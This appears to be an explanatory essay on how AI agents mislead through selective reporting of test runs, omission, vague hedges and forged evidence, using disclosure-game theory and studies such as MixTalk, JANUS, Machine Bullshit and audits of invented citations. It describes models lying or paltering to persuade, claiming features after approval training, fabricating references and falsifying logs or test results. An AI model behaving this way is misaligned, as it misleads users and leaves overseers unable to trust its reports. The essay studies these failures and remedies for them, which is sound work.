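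### One success in twenty tests

Selection can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose an agent tries twenty changes to a program, none of which affects its speed, and tests each one at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one positive result is

$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64.$$

An agent tests twenty changes to a program and reports only one, which made the program faster with a p-value of 0.03. A result that strong would arise by chance 3% of the time in a single test, but 46% of the time in at least one of twenty. A user who knows about all twenty tests can require a p-value below 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive just under 5%. If she sees only the reported test, she can confirm its p-value from the raw data, but she can't tell how surprising the result is.

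### When the number of tests is unknown

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who commits publicly to one experiment and shows the result. The sender may then run more experiments in private and disclose only the results it likes.

Their main example can be restated for a program that is either sound or faulty. The user rejects the program if she thinks the chance that it is sound is below one third, tries it out if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and deploys it if the chance is higher. Rejection is worth 0 to the agent, a trial is worth 2, and deployment is worth 3. Suppose that after the public test she thinks the chance is one half, so she tries the program out. If the agent can privately run a second test that shows for certain whether the program is sound, it can show her a good result and get 3, or hide a bad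 one and still get 2.

Once the user suspects this, she trusts a silent agent less. If more than half of all agents had the second test and ran it, fewer than a third of the silent ones would have sound programs. She would then reject every silent agent, including those that never had a second test.

An agent can avoid this suspicion if the user knows exactly how many private tests it could have run. If the number is three, it can run three uninformative tests and show her all of them, which proves that it has no other results. This doesn't work if she is uncertain enough about the number. Dai and colleagues show that a sender who could gain by selective disclosure after its best public experiment then does worse in every equilibrium than if it could promise to run no other experiments. But the user doesn't need to know the number for certain, because when one number is almost certain, there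 is an equilibrium in which the sender does nearly as well as with such a promise.

A sender may also control where a record begins. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* models a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it admits outside investors. When the fund later shows them its weekly results, it can choose the starting week but can't remove any week after that. The investors don't know when the fund began trading.

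Suppose a fund's weekly results, from oldest to newest, were low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks contain two more highs than lows, and so do the last four. In equilibrium, the fund shows at least the last four, because a fund that had traded for only two weeks couldn't show that many. Funds sometimes include early low results that they could have left out, and investors don't think less of them for it. A few visible failures are therefore poor evidence that a record is complete. For example, a coding agent whose log opens with two failed runs may have left out ten earlier ones.

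### Choosing work whose failures can be hidden

Selective reporting can also change what the sender does. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) describes an agent that picks a project before it knows the outcome. The agent may later get evidence of the outcome, which it can show or hide. The observer doesn't see which project the agent picked or whether it has evidence.

One project is certain to be worth 4, like a routine repair to a program. The other is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, like an ambitious rewrite, so it averages only 3. Suppose the agent cares only about the user's estimate, and the user expects the repair. If she sees no evidence, she estimates 4. An agent that secretly chooses the rewrite can show a 6 and hide a 0. If it gets evidence with probability $q$, its expected payoff is

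$$4(1-q)+q\left(\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot6\right)=4+q.$$

This is more than the 4 it would get from the repair, so the user can't go on expecting the repair. When $q$ is at most one half, the only equilibrium is for the agent to choose the rewrite every time. The user allows for this and her estimates are right on average, but the agent does worse work and ends up with 3 instead of 4. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that such an agent can lose up to half of the payoff it could have had.

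The loss disappears if the agent can't influence which outcomes the user sees, because the agent then gains most by choosing the project with the best average. A challenger who can reveal bad outcomes can also reduce the loss. If the challenger and the agent are equally likely to have evidence, the agent chooses the best project, and if they are almost equally likely, its choice is close to the best. If the challenger is much more likely to have evidence, the agent becomes too cautious. A developer who trains a coding agent on results that the agent selects should expect it to learn to gamble, even if the grader discounts those results correctly.

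### Language models that can omit or lie

If false claims become harder to make, a sender that wants to mislead has more reason to omit facts. Researchers can test language models for this with MixTalk, the game in *Verification Required*. The sender plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or someone selling a used car, and knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4. The receiver has tools for checking half of them, but can make only two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24. For some facts, the sender gains if the receiver's estimate is accurate, and for others, if it is high. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff. If a reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender gets no reward for persuasion in that round.

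The five models that played each other misled in different ways. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best sender in the smaller game, where it invented and exaggerated freely, but did worse in the larger game, where receivers caught it more often. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims but left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance. Gemini 3 Flash left out about half in the smaller game and three quarters in the larger one, and was among the least persuasive senders. This may show that receivers punish omission, but Gemini's poor written justifications may also explain the result. A judging model rated them about 1 out of 5, while the other models scored close to 4.

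The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In a cheap-talk version, without checks or charges for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. In a disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every fact that the sender mentioned. The sender largely stopped fabricating but omitted more, choosing to mention the favourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk, so for this pair, the extra omissions misled the receiver less than the lies they replaced.

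A single pair can't show how models in general respond. The cheap-talk version removed both the checks and the charge for claims, so either change could have encouraged false claims. The researchers also invited omission by instructing the sender to maximise its payoff and to give plausible reasons, such as privacy, for anything it left out.

### The same facts in a different order

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) found much less omission. They wrote 160 scenarios about decisions, such as a family's choice of insurance plan. Each supplies three favourable and three unfavourable facts, all true within the scenario. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in a role such as an enrolment specialist whose programme aims to enrol more families.

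The institutional goal barely changed which facts the summaries included. The share of unfavourable facts included fell from 99.6% to 98.5%, and the share of favourable facts from 99.3% to 98.9%. The order of the facts changed more. When Giannouris and colleagues paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often with the goal, counting ties as half. The wording also moved towards the goal in all 12 configurations, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

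In one pair of summaries, the neutral version called the insurance plan's yearly limit of 8,900 dollars on a family's costs "high", while the version with a goal called it "just" 8,900 dollars. The plan covers care outside its network only in listed emergencies, and the second version presented this as an "emergency safety net". A checker that looked only for the six facts would have passed both summaries.

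To see whether such changes matter to people, two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which had been written for a goal. In 56% of judgements on the 25 pairs with the largest measured shifts, they picked the goal-driven summary as the one that gave a better impression than the facts justified. The figure was 14% for the 25 pairs with the smallest shifts. The annotators had the full list of facts, so the test shows that they could recognise a misleading summary, but it doesn't measure how far the summary would have misled someone who read nothing else.

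Incentives probably explain most of the difference between the two studies' findings on omission. A MixTalk sender is charged for each claim, risks its whole reward if the receiver catches a lie, and loses nothing directly by staying silent. The models in *JANUS* had no payoff and faced no checks, and a summary of six short facts has room for all of them. The models could serve the goal by changing the order and wording, which MixTalk mostly rules out because its claims are numbers. Even so, 7% of the *JANUS* summaries written with a goal left out at least one fact, compared with 3% of neutral ones.

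A long coding agent session may contain hundreds of commands and results, so even an impartial report has to leave out most of them. A developer therefore has to decide which results the user needs. She can't treat every omission as suspicious, as MixTalk's receiver might, or count six facts, as Giannouris and colleagues could.

### Omission without a motive

Models also leave out important facts when they have nothing to gain by it. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service agents, which can see rules and records that the customer can't. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from an order that hadn't been sent, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer decided not to cancel. Another agent, which had to write private reasoning before each step, asked only why the customer wanted to cancel,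 and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

Forcing agents to reason privately sometimes improved their work and sometimes made it worse across five models and three kinds of service. GPT-4.1's rate of completing a retail task in two independent attempts fell from 63% to 52%, but its rate on airline tasks rose from 31% to 41%. More private reasoning did not reliably lead to longer replies to the customer.

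Li and colleagues then tested whether missing information had caused some of the failures. They returned to the customer's last decision before the agent first changed an order or booking, added information that a successful conversation had included and the failed one had not, and let the conversation continue. This corrected the agent's first change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the reply longer. But 20% of the conversations eventually succeeded with the added information and 19% with the longer reply, so one missing fact was rarely the only problem.

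A user who reads every omission as concealment would misjudge these agents. The second agent gained nothing by leaving out the cancellation rule, and it would have left out good news too. The sceptical reading assumes that senders omit information deliberately, so it becomes less accurate the more often they just forget.

### Silence that the agent is entitled to

An agent should sometimes withhold information. When it negotiates a lease, for example, the landlord would benefit from learning the most its user can pay. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides what such an agent knows into facts that are safe to disclose and facts the other party could exploit. Current models don't reliably make this distinction. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and the limits on the lease she could accept.

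Huang and colleagues trained smaller models to keep such facts back. Another language model played the other party and tried to reconstruct the private facts from each reply. The reward was

$$R=U-0.5L,$$

where $U$ measures progress on the user's task and $L$ is the share of exploitable information that the other party recovered, weighted by severity. Suppose the private facts are a budget with weight 3 and a moving date with weight 1. A reply that completes the task but gives away the budget has $U=1$ and $L=0.75$, so it earns 0.625 instead of 1. Training reduced leakage in single replies by 31 to 44 percentage points for models with eight billion parameters.

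Withholding is harder when someone insists on an explanation. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which language models assign work for four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in confidence that they won't work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of the two women has to work with him. Another agent keeps asking what the real obstacle is. Alice's agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the true one, decline to explain, or give in.

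The experiment included 140 agents running on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of the 135 gave false or misleading reasons. The 107 include both agents that lied and agents that misled by citing a true consideration, such as another commitment, as though it were the real reason. The figure isn't an estimate of how often agents mislead in ordinary offices, because Taraz and colleagues deliberately closed off the easy ways out, such as handing the decision to someone else.

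Without confidentiality instructions, 71% of agents revealed the private preference. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific instruction reduced it to 1%.

When agents are allowed to keep some results confidential, users can infer less from silence. Suppose 100 coding agents report to users, and 20 are hiding a failed test. If the other 80 all publish their results, every silent agent has a failure. But if 30 of those 80 withhold their results because the tests used a client's private data, only 20 of the 50 silent agents are hiding a failure, so silence implies a 40% chance of one. The effect is the same as in Dye's model, where some managers have nothing to disclose, but confidentiality is an easier excuse to invent because an agent with a failed test can claim that its data were private too, and the user can't look at the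 data to check.

A developer can limit this by deciding beforehand which subjects are confidential. The user can then still treat silence about any other subject as a warning. The agent has to refuse every question about the confidential subjects, even when the answer would be harmless. If Alice's agent declined to give reasons only when they were private, its refusal would reveal that she had a private reason. If the user needs more than a refusal, someone allowed to see the private data could confirm whether the tests passed.

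### Making omissions visible

In the benchmark example, the simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand. A developer can register which tests an agent will run, how many times, and how it will summarise the results. If the agent has to run the benchmark ten times and report the mean, it cannot report only a lucky run.

Registration works only if someone enforces it. Drug companies must register some clinical trials and report the results. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, who found that only 40.9% of the trials they examined met the one-year reporting deadline. Companies can also run further trials after a drug's approval without registering them. Merck delayed publishing data from such trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

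A developer of coding agents can do better by having the test software publish every run without the agent's help. The user then knows the number of runs and can make the correction herself. If there are too many runs to read, the software can pick some at random. In the benchmark example, a randomly chosen run averages 0.5, the agent's true average. Random selection also removes the agent's reason to prefer risky projects, because the agent can no longer hide the failures.

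The agent might still copy the program and test it somewhere that keeps no record. Limiting its computing time would help, because if it had time for only ten runs and the record shows ten, it can't have done any others elsewhere.

Publishing every run doesn't control how the agent describes the runs. Instructions can help, at least in small models. When Giannouris and colleagues added a request to cover every fact without softening or amplifying it, the shift in wording fell from 0.18 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.23 to 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues asked agents to tell customers about relevant rules, options and consequences before asking for a decision. Among agents required to reason privately, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52% to 58% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59% to 63%.

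A grader could also directly test the impression a report gives. It would give the agent's report to a second model that hasn't seen the log, ask that model how many tests passed or how well the program works, and mark the report down if the answer differs from the full record. A report that lists ten true successes and leaves out thirty failures would then score badly. The weakness of this method is that the second model may not read reports as people do, so training could favour wording that informs the model but still misleads the user.

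## Vague and hedged answers

An agent that has to report its test results can still report them vaguely. If three of ten tests passed, "between three and ten tests passed" is true. A sceptical user assumes the lowest number in the range, 3, so the agent gains nothing by being vague. A user who takes the range at face value averages it to 6.5.

If some users take ranges at face value, the agent does best by giving a range from its own count to the top of the scale, because no other true range raises those users' estimates as much.

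### Which reading people choose

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested vague disclosure with 158 people in Munich. Each sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and earned more when the receiver guessed high, while receivers earned more for accurate guesses. In one version, senders could show any range that contained their number, or stay silent. Senders with a 2, 3 or 4 most often sent the range from their own number up to 5, as the theory predicts.

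The guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its midpoint. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, when the true number lay 13% of the way up. Users who read "between three and ten" like this would estimate 4.75 passes, so an agent with three passes would gain by being vague. Receivers saw the true number after each of the 15 rounds, and their average guess fell from 32% of the way up in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, which was still too high.

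In the other version, senders could show only the exact number or nothing, and they disclosed less often, in 51.5% of rounds compared with 75%. Receivers who tended to take messages at face value made smaller errors under this rule. Across all receivers, the improvement was distinguishable from chance only when Deversi and colleagues left out rounds in which senders acted against their own interests. Their model predicts a clearer benefit. If half of all receivers are naive, it gives an average squared error of 1.15 with ranges and 0.75 with exact numbers or silence.

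An exact report can also mislead if it is hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required senders to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but let them split it into up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had a minute to work out the total. More than 72% of senders with a 1 or 2 used at least 15 numbers, and more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 used five or fewer.

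When a report contained 16 to 20 numbers, receivers guessed 4.19 on average, while the true average was 3.63. Most of them knew that long reports tended to mean low numbers. When asked afterwards, receivers even underestimated the average number behind such reports, putting it at 2.51. But a third of those who took an addition test overestimated their score, and Jin and colleagues think many receivers trusted their own hurried sums too much. A receiver whose sum comes to 7 should suspect a mistake, because a sender with a 7 would probably have written "7". Feedback after every round didn't solve this problem, although it had greatly improved guesses about silent senders in the same researchers' earlier experiment.

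### Uncertainty, refusal and empty hedges

The ranges in these experiments had clear limits, but most vague language doesn't. For example, "The program should run, though results may vary" is compatible with every outcome. It resembles a statement of uncertainty, such as "there is a 70% chance that it runs", and a refusal, such as "I don't know", both of which can be entirely honest.

A user can distinguish a statement of uncertainty, a refusal and an empty hedge by asking what result would count against the answer, either in this case or over many similar ones. Results can count against a statement of uncertainty, which is calibrated if they match the stated chances over many answers. A refusal openly makes no claim. An empty hedge looks like an answer, but no result could count against it.

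Suppose a user asks whether a program will handle her customer's file:

| Answer | What would count against it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 70% chance that it runs." | Many more or many fewer than 70 successes in 100 such answers | Statement of uncertainty |
| "It will probably run." | Success in fewer than half of such cases, if "probably" means more than 50% | Statement of uncertainty, once someone defines the word |
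| "I don't know, because I haven't run it." | Nothing about the program, but a log could show that the agent did run it | Refusal |
| "It should run, though results may vary with the file." | Nothing | Empty hedge |
| "It may fail on large files, because it loads the whole file into memory." | Code that reads the file in pieces | Cautious wording with a checkable reason |

The last two answers both contain "may", so a grader can't find empty hedges by searching for cautious words. Some vague answers also make claims that could be false. If ten tests were run, "between three and ten passed" is false when only two passed, unlike "between zero and ten passed", which is true whatever the result.

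The test doesn't establish whether a refusal is sincere. For that, the user needs a record of the agent's actions.

### What training for approval does to answers

A developer who trains a model on users' ratings may encourage evasive answers without intending to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this effect. They took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They looked for four forms of it:

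- Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Paltering includes citing a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risks.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases".
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without support.

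The language model o3-mini used written criteria to label the forms each reply contained. Liang and colleagues compared its labels with the judgements of 1,200 people in one study and 300 in another. People often disagreed, which suggests that the categories have unclear boundaries. The model's labels matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed.

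Liang and colleagues also measured indifference to truth directly. They asked a model a multiple-choice question about a fact and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. They then recorded whether its reply to the user claimed that the fact was true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). Their Bullshit Index is

$$BI=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. A model whose claims follow its beliefs scores near 0. So does a model that always claims the opposite of what it believes, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1.

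The main experiment simulated a shop where a customer asked for a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way. Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the customer's immediate satisfaction as the reward.

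When the information didn't mention the feature, Llama 3 8B originally told the customer that it was unknown in 62% of cases and claimed that the product had it in 21%. After training, those figures were 10% and 84.5%. When the product lacked the feature, false claims that it was present rose from 12% to 68%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs had not become much less accurate, so the main change was that it had stopped reporting them. More than 80% of its replies now earned the top satisfaction rating.

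All four forms became more common. The table also gives each form's estimated effect on how well the customer's purchase turned out, with the other three held constant:

| Form | Increase in the shop | Increase in other advice scenarios | Effect on the customer before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
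| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on customers before or after training, and weasel words had none after it. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became the most harmful form. A developer who wants to protect customers should therefore worry more about misleading facts than about vague phrasing, at least in a shop like this one.

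The advice scenarios come from BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 situations in which an assistant sells or recommends something. Liang and colleagues used it to test chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it replies. The prompting consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Most models used fewer weasel words, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

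Chain-of-thought prompting didn't significantly change the Bullshit Index, which went from 0.952 to 0.955 in GPT-4o-mini and from 0.987 to 0.958 in GPT-4o. Both models started so close to the maximum of 1 that an increase would have been hard to detect. The correlations printed beside these scores are ten times too large to match them, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

Telling assistants to serve both the user and a company with its own interests increased all four forms. On political questions, weasel words were the most common form in all five models tested. They appeared in up to 91% of GPT-4o-mini's replies about conspiracy theories.

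These are old models, and the two in the training experiment were small. The shop was also an extreme case, because the customers who rated the replies rewarded good news without being able to see whether a product had the feature they wanted. The result may not apply to raters who find out what they bought.

### Charging for wrong answers

Automatic grading can discourage "I don't know" too. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam in which students do best by filling in every blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

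They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and charging for errors. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. At $t=0.75$, an error costs 3 points and the expected score is $4p-3$. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.6 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6, so it should abstain. The charge differs from a fine for lying because it also falls on honest mistakes.

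The rule doesn't specify a score for an empty hedge. If the grader counts a hedge as neither right nor wrong, it earns 0, the same as "I don't know", and the model has no reason to prefer admitting ignorance. Suppose the grader instead gives a hedge 0.1 points for seeming helpful. Hedging then scores higher than abstaining, and it has a higher expected score than any answer the model is less than 77.5% sure of. If a hedge earns 0.5 points, that threshold rises to 87.5%. Training on these scores would lead the model to replace honest abstentions with hedges, and then some good answers as well.

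Treating empty hedges as wrong answers would remove the incentive to give them, but the grader has to recognise them. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a language model that counted a reply as an abstention if it made no real attempt to answer. Another method looked for an abstaining phrase in the first sentence. For one model at $t=0.75$, switching between these methods changed the average score for the same replies by about 0.27 points.

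A grader can discourage needlessly wide ranges by deducting points for width. Suppose it gives one point if the true number of passing tests lies in the reported range, and deducts 0.1 for every number in the range beyond the first. An agent that knows three tests passed scores 1 for "three" and 0.3 for "between three and ten". "Between zero and ten" scores 0, the same as a refusal. An unsure agent can still raise its expected score by widening its range, but only by adding numbers that each have more than a 10% chance of being right.

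### Turning hedges into probabilities

The grader can also ask for a probability. If a model gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being correct, and that estimate is accurate, between 61 and 79 of them will almost always be correct. If only 50 are correct, the model's stated confidence was too high.

A scoring rule is proper if the model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. One example is the Brier score, a penalty of $(q-x)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance is $p$, the expected penalty is

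$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average, and stating either 50% or 90% costs 0.25.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $x$, and the true probability were 70%. The average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would teach the model to sound certain.

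The Brier score also penalises cautious answers that carry little information. Suppose half of all programs run. A model that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated and receives an average penalty of 0.25 per answer. A model that correctly sorts the programs into those with a 90% chance of running and those with a 10% chance is also calibrated, but its average penalty is only 0.09.

Used alone, the Brier score has a flaw in training, because a model can write nonsense, state 0% confidence and pay nothing. The threshold rule suggests a remedy. Rescale it so that a right answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0, which leaves the best choice unchanged. Answering instead of abstaining then gains $x-t$. A model that states $q$ should answer at every threshold below $q$, so its average gain over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

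$$\int_0^q (x-t)\,dt=qx-\frac{q^2}{2}.$$

Doubling this gives $x-(q-x)^2$, or one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. An honest model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p^2$, so a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence scores zero, and the model can raise its expected score by finding answers more likely to be right. Moon notes that, in general, proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold rules.

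The developer still has to choose the questions. A model that chose its own claims could report mostly trivial statements with 99% confidence and build an excellent record, but the developer would learn little from it about the model's harder answers.

### Whether models learn to use their confidence

Language models have some usable information about their own accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a calibrated measure of confidence predicted when Gemma 27B would abstain. But when the model was not given a threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence fell to about 39%. Under the rule with $t=0.75$, an answer at 40% confidence loses 1.4 points on average.

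Announcing the threshold doesn't seem to be enough. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. At a threshold of $t=0.75$, every version scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it, so the models were responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the threshold.

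The models' stated confidence had little connection with whether they answered. They answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Larger models may do better. Moon describes a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

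Training has had mixed results. Moon cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which fine-tuning taught models to state calibrated confidence. Getting a model to act on a threshold looks harder. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that models' decisions were insensitive to the threshold after reinforcement learning that included it in the prompt. In the same year, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained to handle different penalties responded only weakly to them, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well when the penalty was high. Che and colleagues reported in 2026 that training with an option to abstain can produce a model that always abstains.

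Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on the right decisions at two thresholds. The model didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained at four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions departed too often from the rule it had learned.

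A developer can have the model supply a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold, rather than relying on the model's decision. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, then adjusting the resulting probabilities to match the answers' real accuracy. At $t=0.5$, this scored better than offering the models "I abstain", as long as the adjustment used the same set of questions as the test. When Moon made the adjustment on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse than offering "I abstain" at $t=0.75$. The reliability of a stated "80%" therefore depends on the most recent comparison with known answers, which has to use questions like the ones people will ask.

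## Forged citations, data and test results

Even when a user insists on evidence and exact figures, the model may make up the evidence. Unraveling depends on the assumption that a false claim can't come with proof, and forged evidence violates that assumption.

Suppose 60% of a model's claims are supported, and every supported claim comes with evidence. Unsupported claims come with forged evidence with probability $f$, and the user can't tell it from the real thing. When she sees evidence, the chance that the claim is supported is

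$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4f}.$$

This is 97% at $f=0.05$ and 75% at $f=0.5$. At $f=1$ it is 60%, which is what she believed before seeing any evidence.

In this example, a claim without evidence is always unsupported, so readers are still right to treat missing evidence as a sign of an unsupported claim, but they can do so less often as $f$ rises. Of 100 claims, 38 come without evidence at $f=0.05$, 20 at $f=0.5$ and none at $f=1$.

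Checking helps most when forgery is common. If every unsupported claim carries forged evidence ($f=1$) and a check exposes nine forgeries in ten, passing the check raises the user's belief in the claim from 60% to 94%. If only 5% of unsupported claims carry forged evidence ($f=0.05$), the same check raises it from 97% to almost 100%. If the check also rejects one genuine item in ten, a pass at $f=1$ still raises belief to 93%, but a failure no longer proves forgery, because one failed item in seven would be genuine.

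### When a sender can falsify only some findings

Many senders can exaggerate a result somewhat but can't invent one. *Covert learning and disclosure* analyses a sender of this kind that also chooses in secret what to find out. Its main example can be restated with a program that has a 25% chance of being sound. The agent can run any test without the user seeing which one it chose. If it finds that the program is at least 50% likely to be sound, it can attach a certificate to that effect. An agent that found 50% can therefore pass for one that found 80%, but an agent that found 10% can't. The agent earns nothing if the user then believes the program is less than 40% likely to be sound, 1 point if that belief is between 40% and 80%, and 3 points if it is 80% or higher.

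The agent would prefer a demanding test, where a pass means 80%. Programs would pass it 31% of the time, and the agent would earn 0.94 points on average. But the user can't see the test, so the agent would do better by secretly switching to an easier one that yields the same certificate more often. This incentive disappears only at the easiest test that still yields the certificate, which programs pass half the time. The user expects the agent to use that test and takes the certificate to mean 50%, so the agent earns 0.5 points.

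Suppose the agent can also get a certificate for 90%. It runs a test that programs pass 28% of the time, and a pass is worth 3 points, so it earns 0.83 points on average. The agent gains because it can no longer claim 90% based on a weaker finding, and the user learns more too. But more checking doesn't always help the agent. If no certificate can prove anything good enough to improve the user's response, adding one may only make her suspicious when the agent says it knows nothing.

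The user is never fooled in either version, because the agent reveals everything it has learned. The scope for falsification affects how much the agent chooses to learn. The user does best when the agent can prove only that the program is certainly sound, and gets no credit for anything less. The agent then runs a test that determines whether the program is sound. This result assumes that such a test exists and takes no resources to run, which is rarely true of software.

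*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models an agent who can secretly change what a test measures, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. One of its examples is a car maker whose software lowers emissions only while a regulator is measuring them.

Suppose the user wants every program with a true quality of at least 50 out of 100. The agent gains 1 point if a program is accepted and loses 0.05 points for each unit by which it inflates the measured quality. If the pass mark is 50, any program above 30 is worth inflating, so the user accepts many bad ones. If she raises the mark to 70, a program of quality 50 is just worth inflating and anything worse isn't. She then gets exactly the programs she wants, though those between 50 and 69 pass by cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test has to induce it.

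The test gets weaker as agents lose less by falsifying. If each unit of falsification takes only 0.0125 points from the agent, the mark would have to be 130, which is off the scale. The best the user can do is set it at 100 and accept some bad programs at random. For example, she accepts a program of quality 40 a quarter of the time, so its agent has nothing to gain by inflating its score. If falsifying takes no points from the agent, the user learns nothing from the test unless she can detect the falsification.

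Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, find a related limit for an employer who keeps an agent on probation and can't commit to her own future decisions. To deter manipulation, she must limit how intensively she tests the agent at any moment. She either decides correctly after a delay that lowers her payoff or decides at once and risks a mistake.

A language model can write a false log as easily as a true one, so any deterrent to falsifying has to come from elsewhere, such as a user who looks for forgeries.

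### Invented references

Forged citations are the easiest forgeries to count, because they can be checked by whether the cited work exists. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up the 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. About 42% had no confirmed match. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was worse than the 48.8% for its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5. None of the ten is among today's leading models.

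These rates probably overstate how much the models invented. When Naser had another model search the web for a sample of the citations, 8 of the 75 classed as invented turned out to be real, as did 71 of 75 near matches, which the main rates don't count as confirmed. Failed searches can also inflate the rates. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models' orthodontic advice, found that counting crashed lookups as missing works raised the measured prevalence of hallucinations from 74.2% to 89.8%.

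A model can also avoid inventing references by being vague. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about a children's operation. Reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a system for medical questions, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. They found no fabricated citations among Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40, but 34 of those mentioned guidelines too generally for a reader to find the source. A grader that penalised only fabricated citations would not penalise those 34.

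Authors remove many invented references before they publish, but not all. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Because some genuine references always fail to match a database, the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued.

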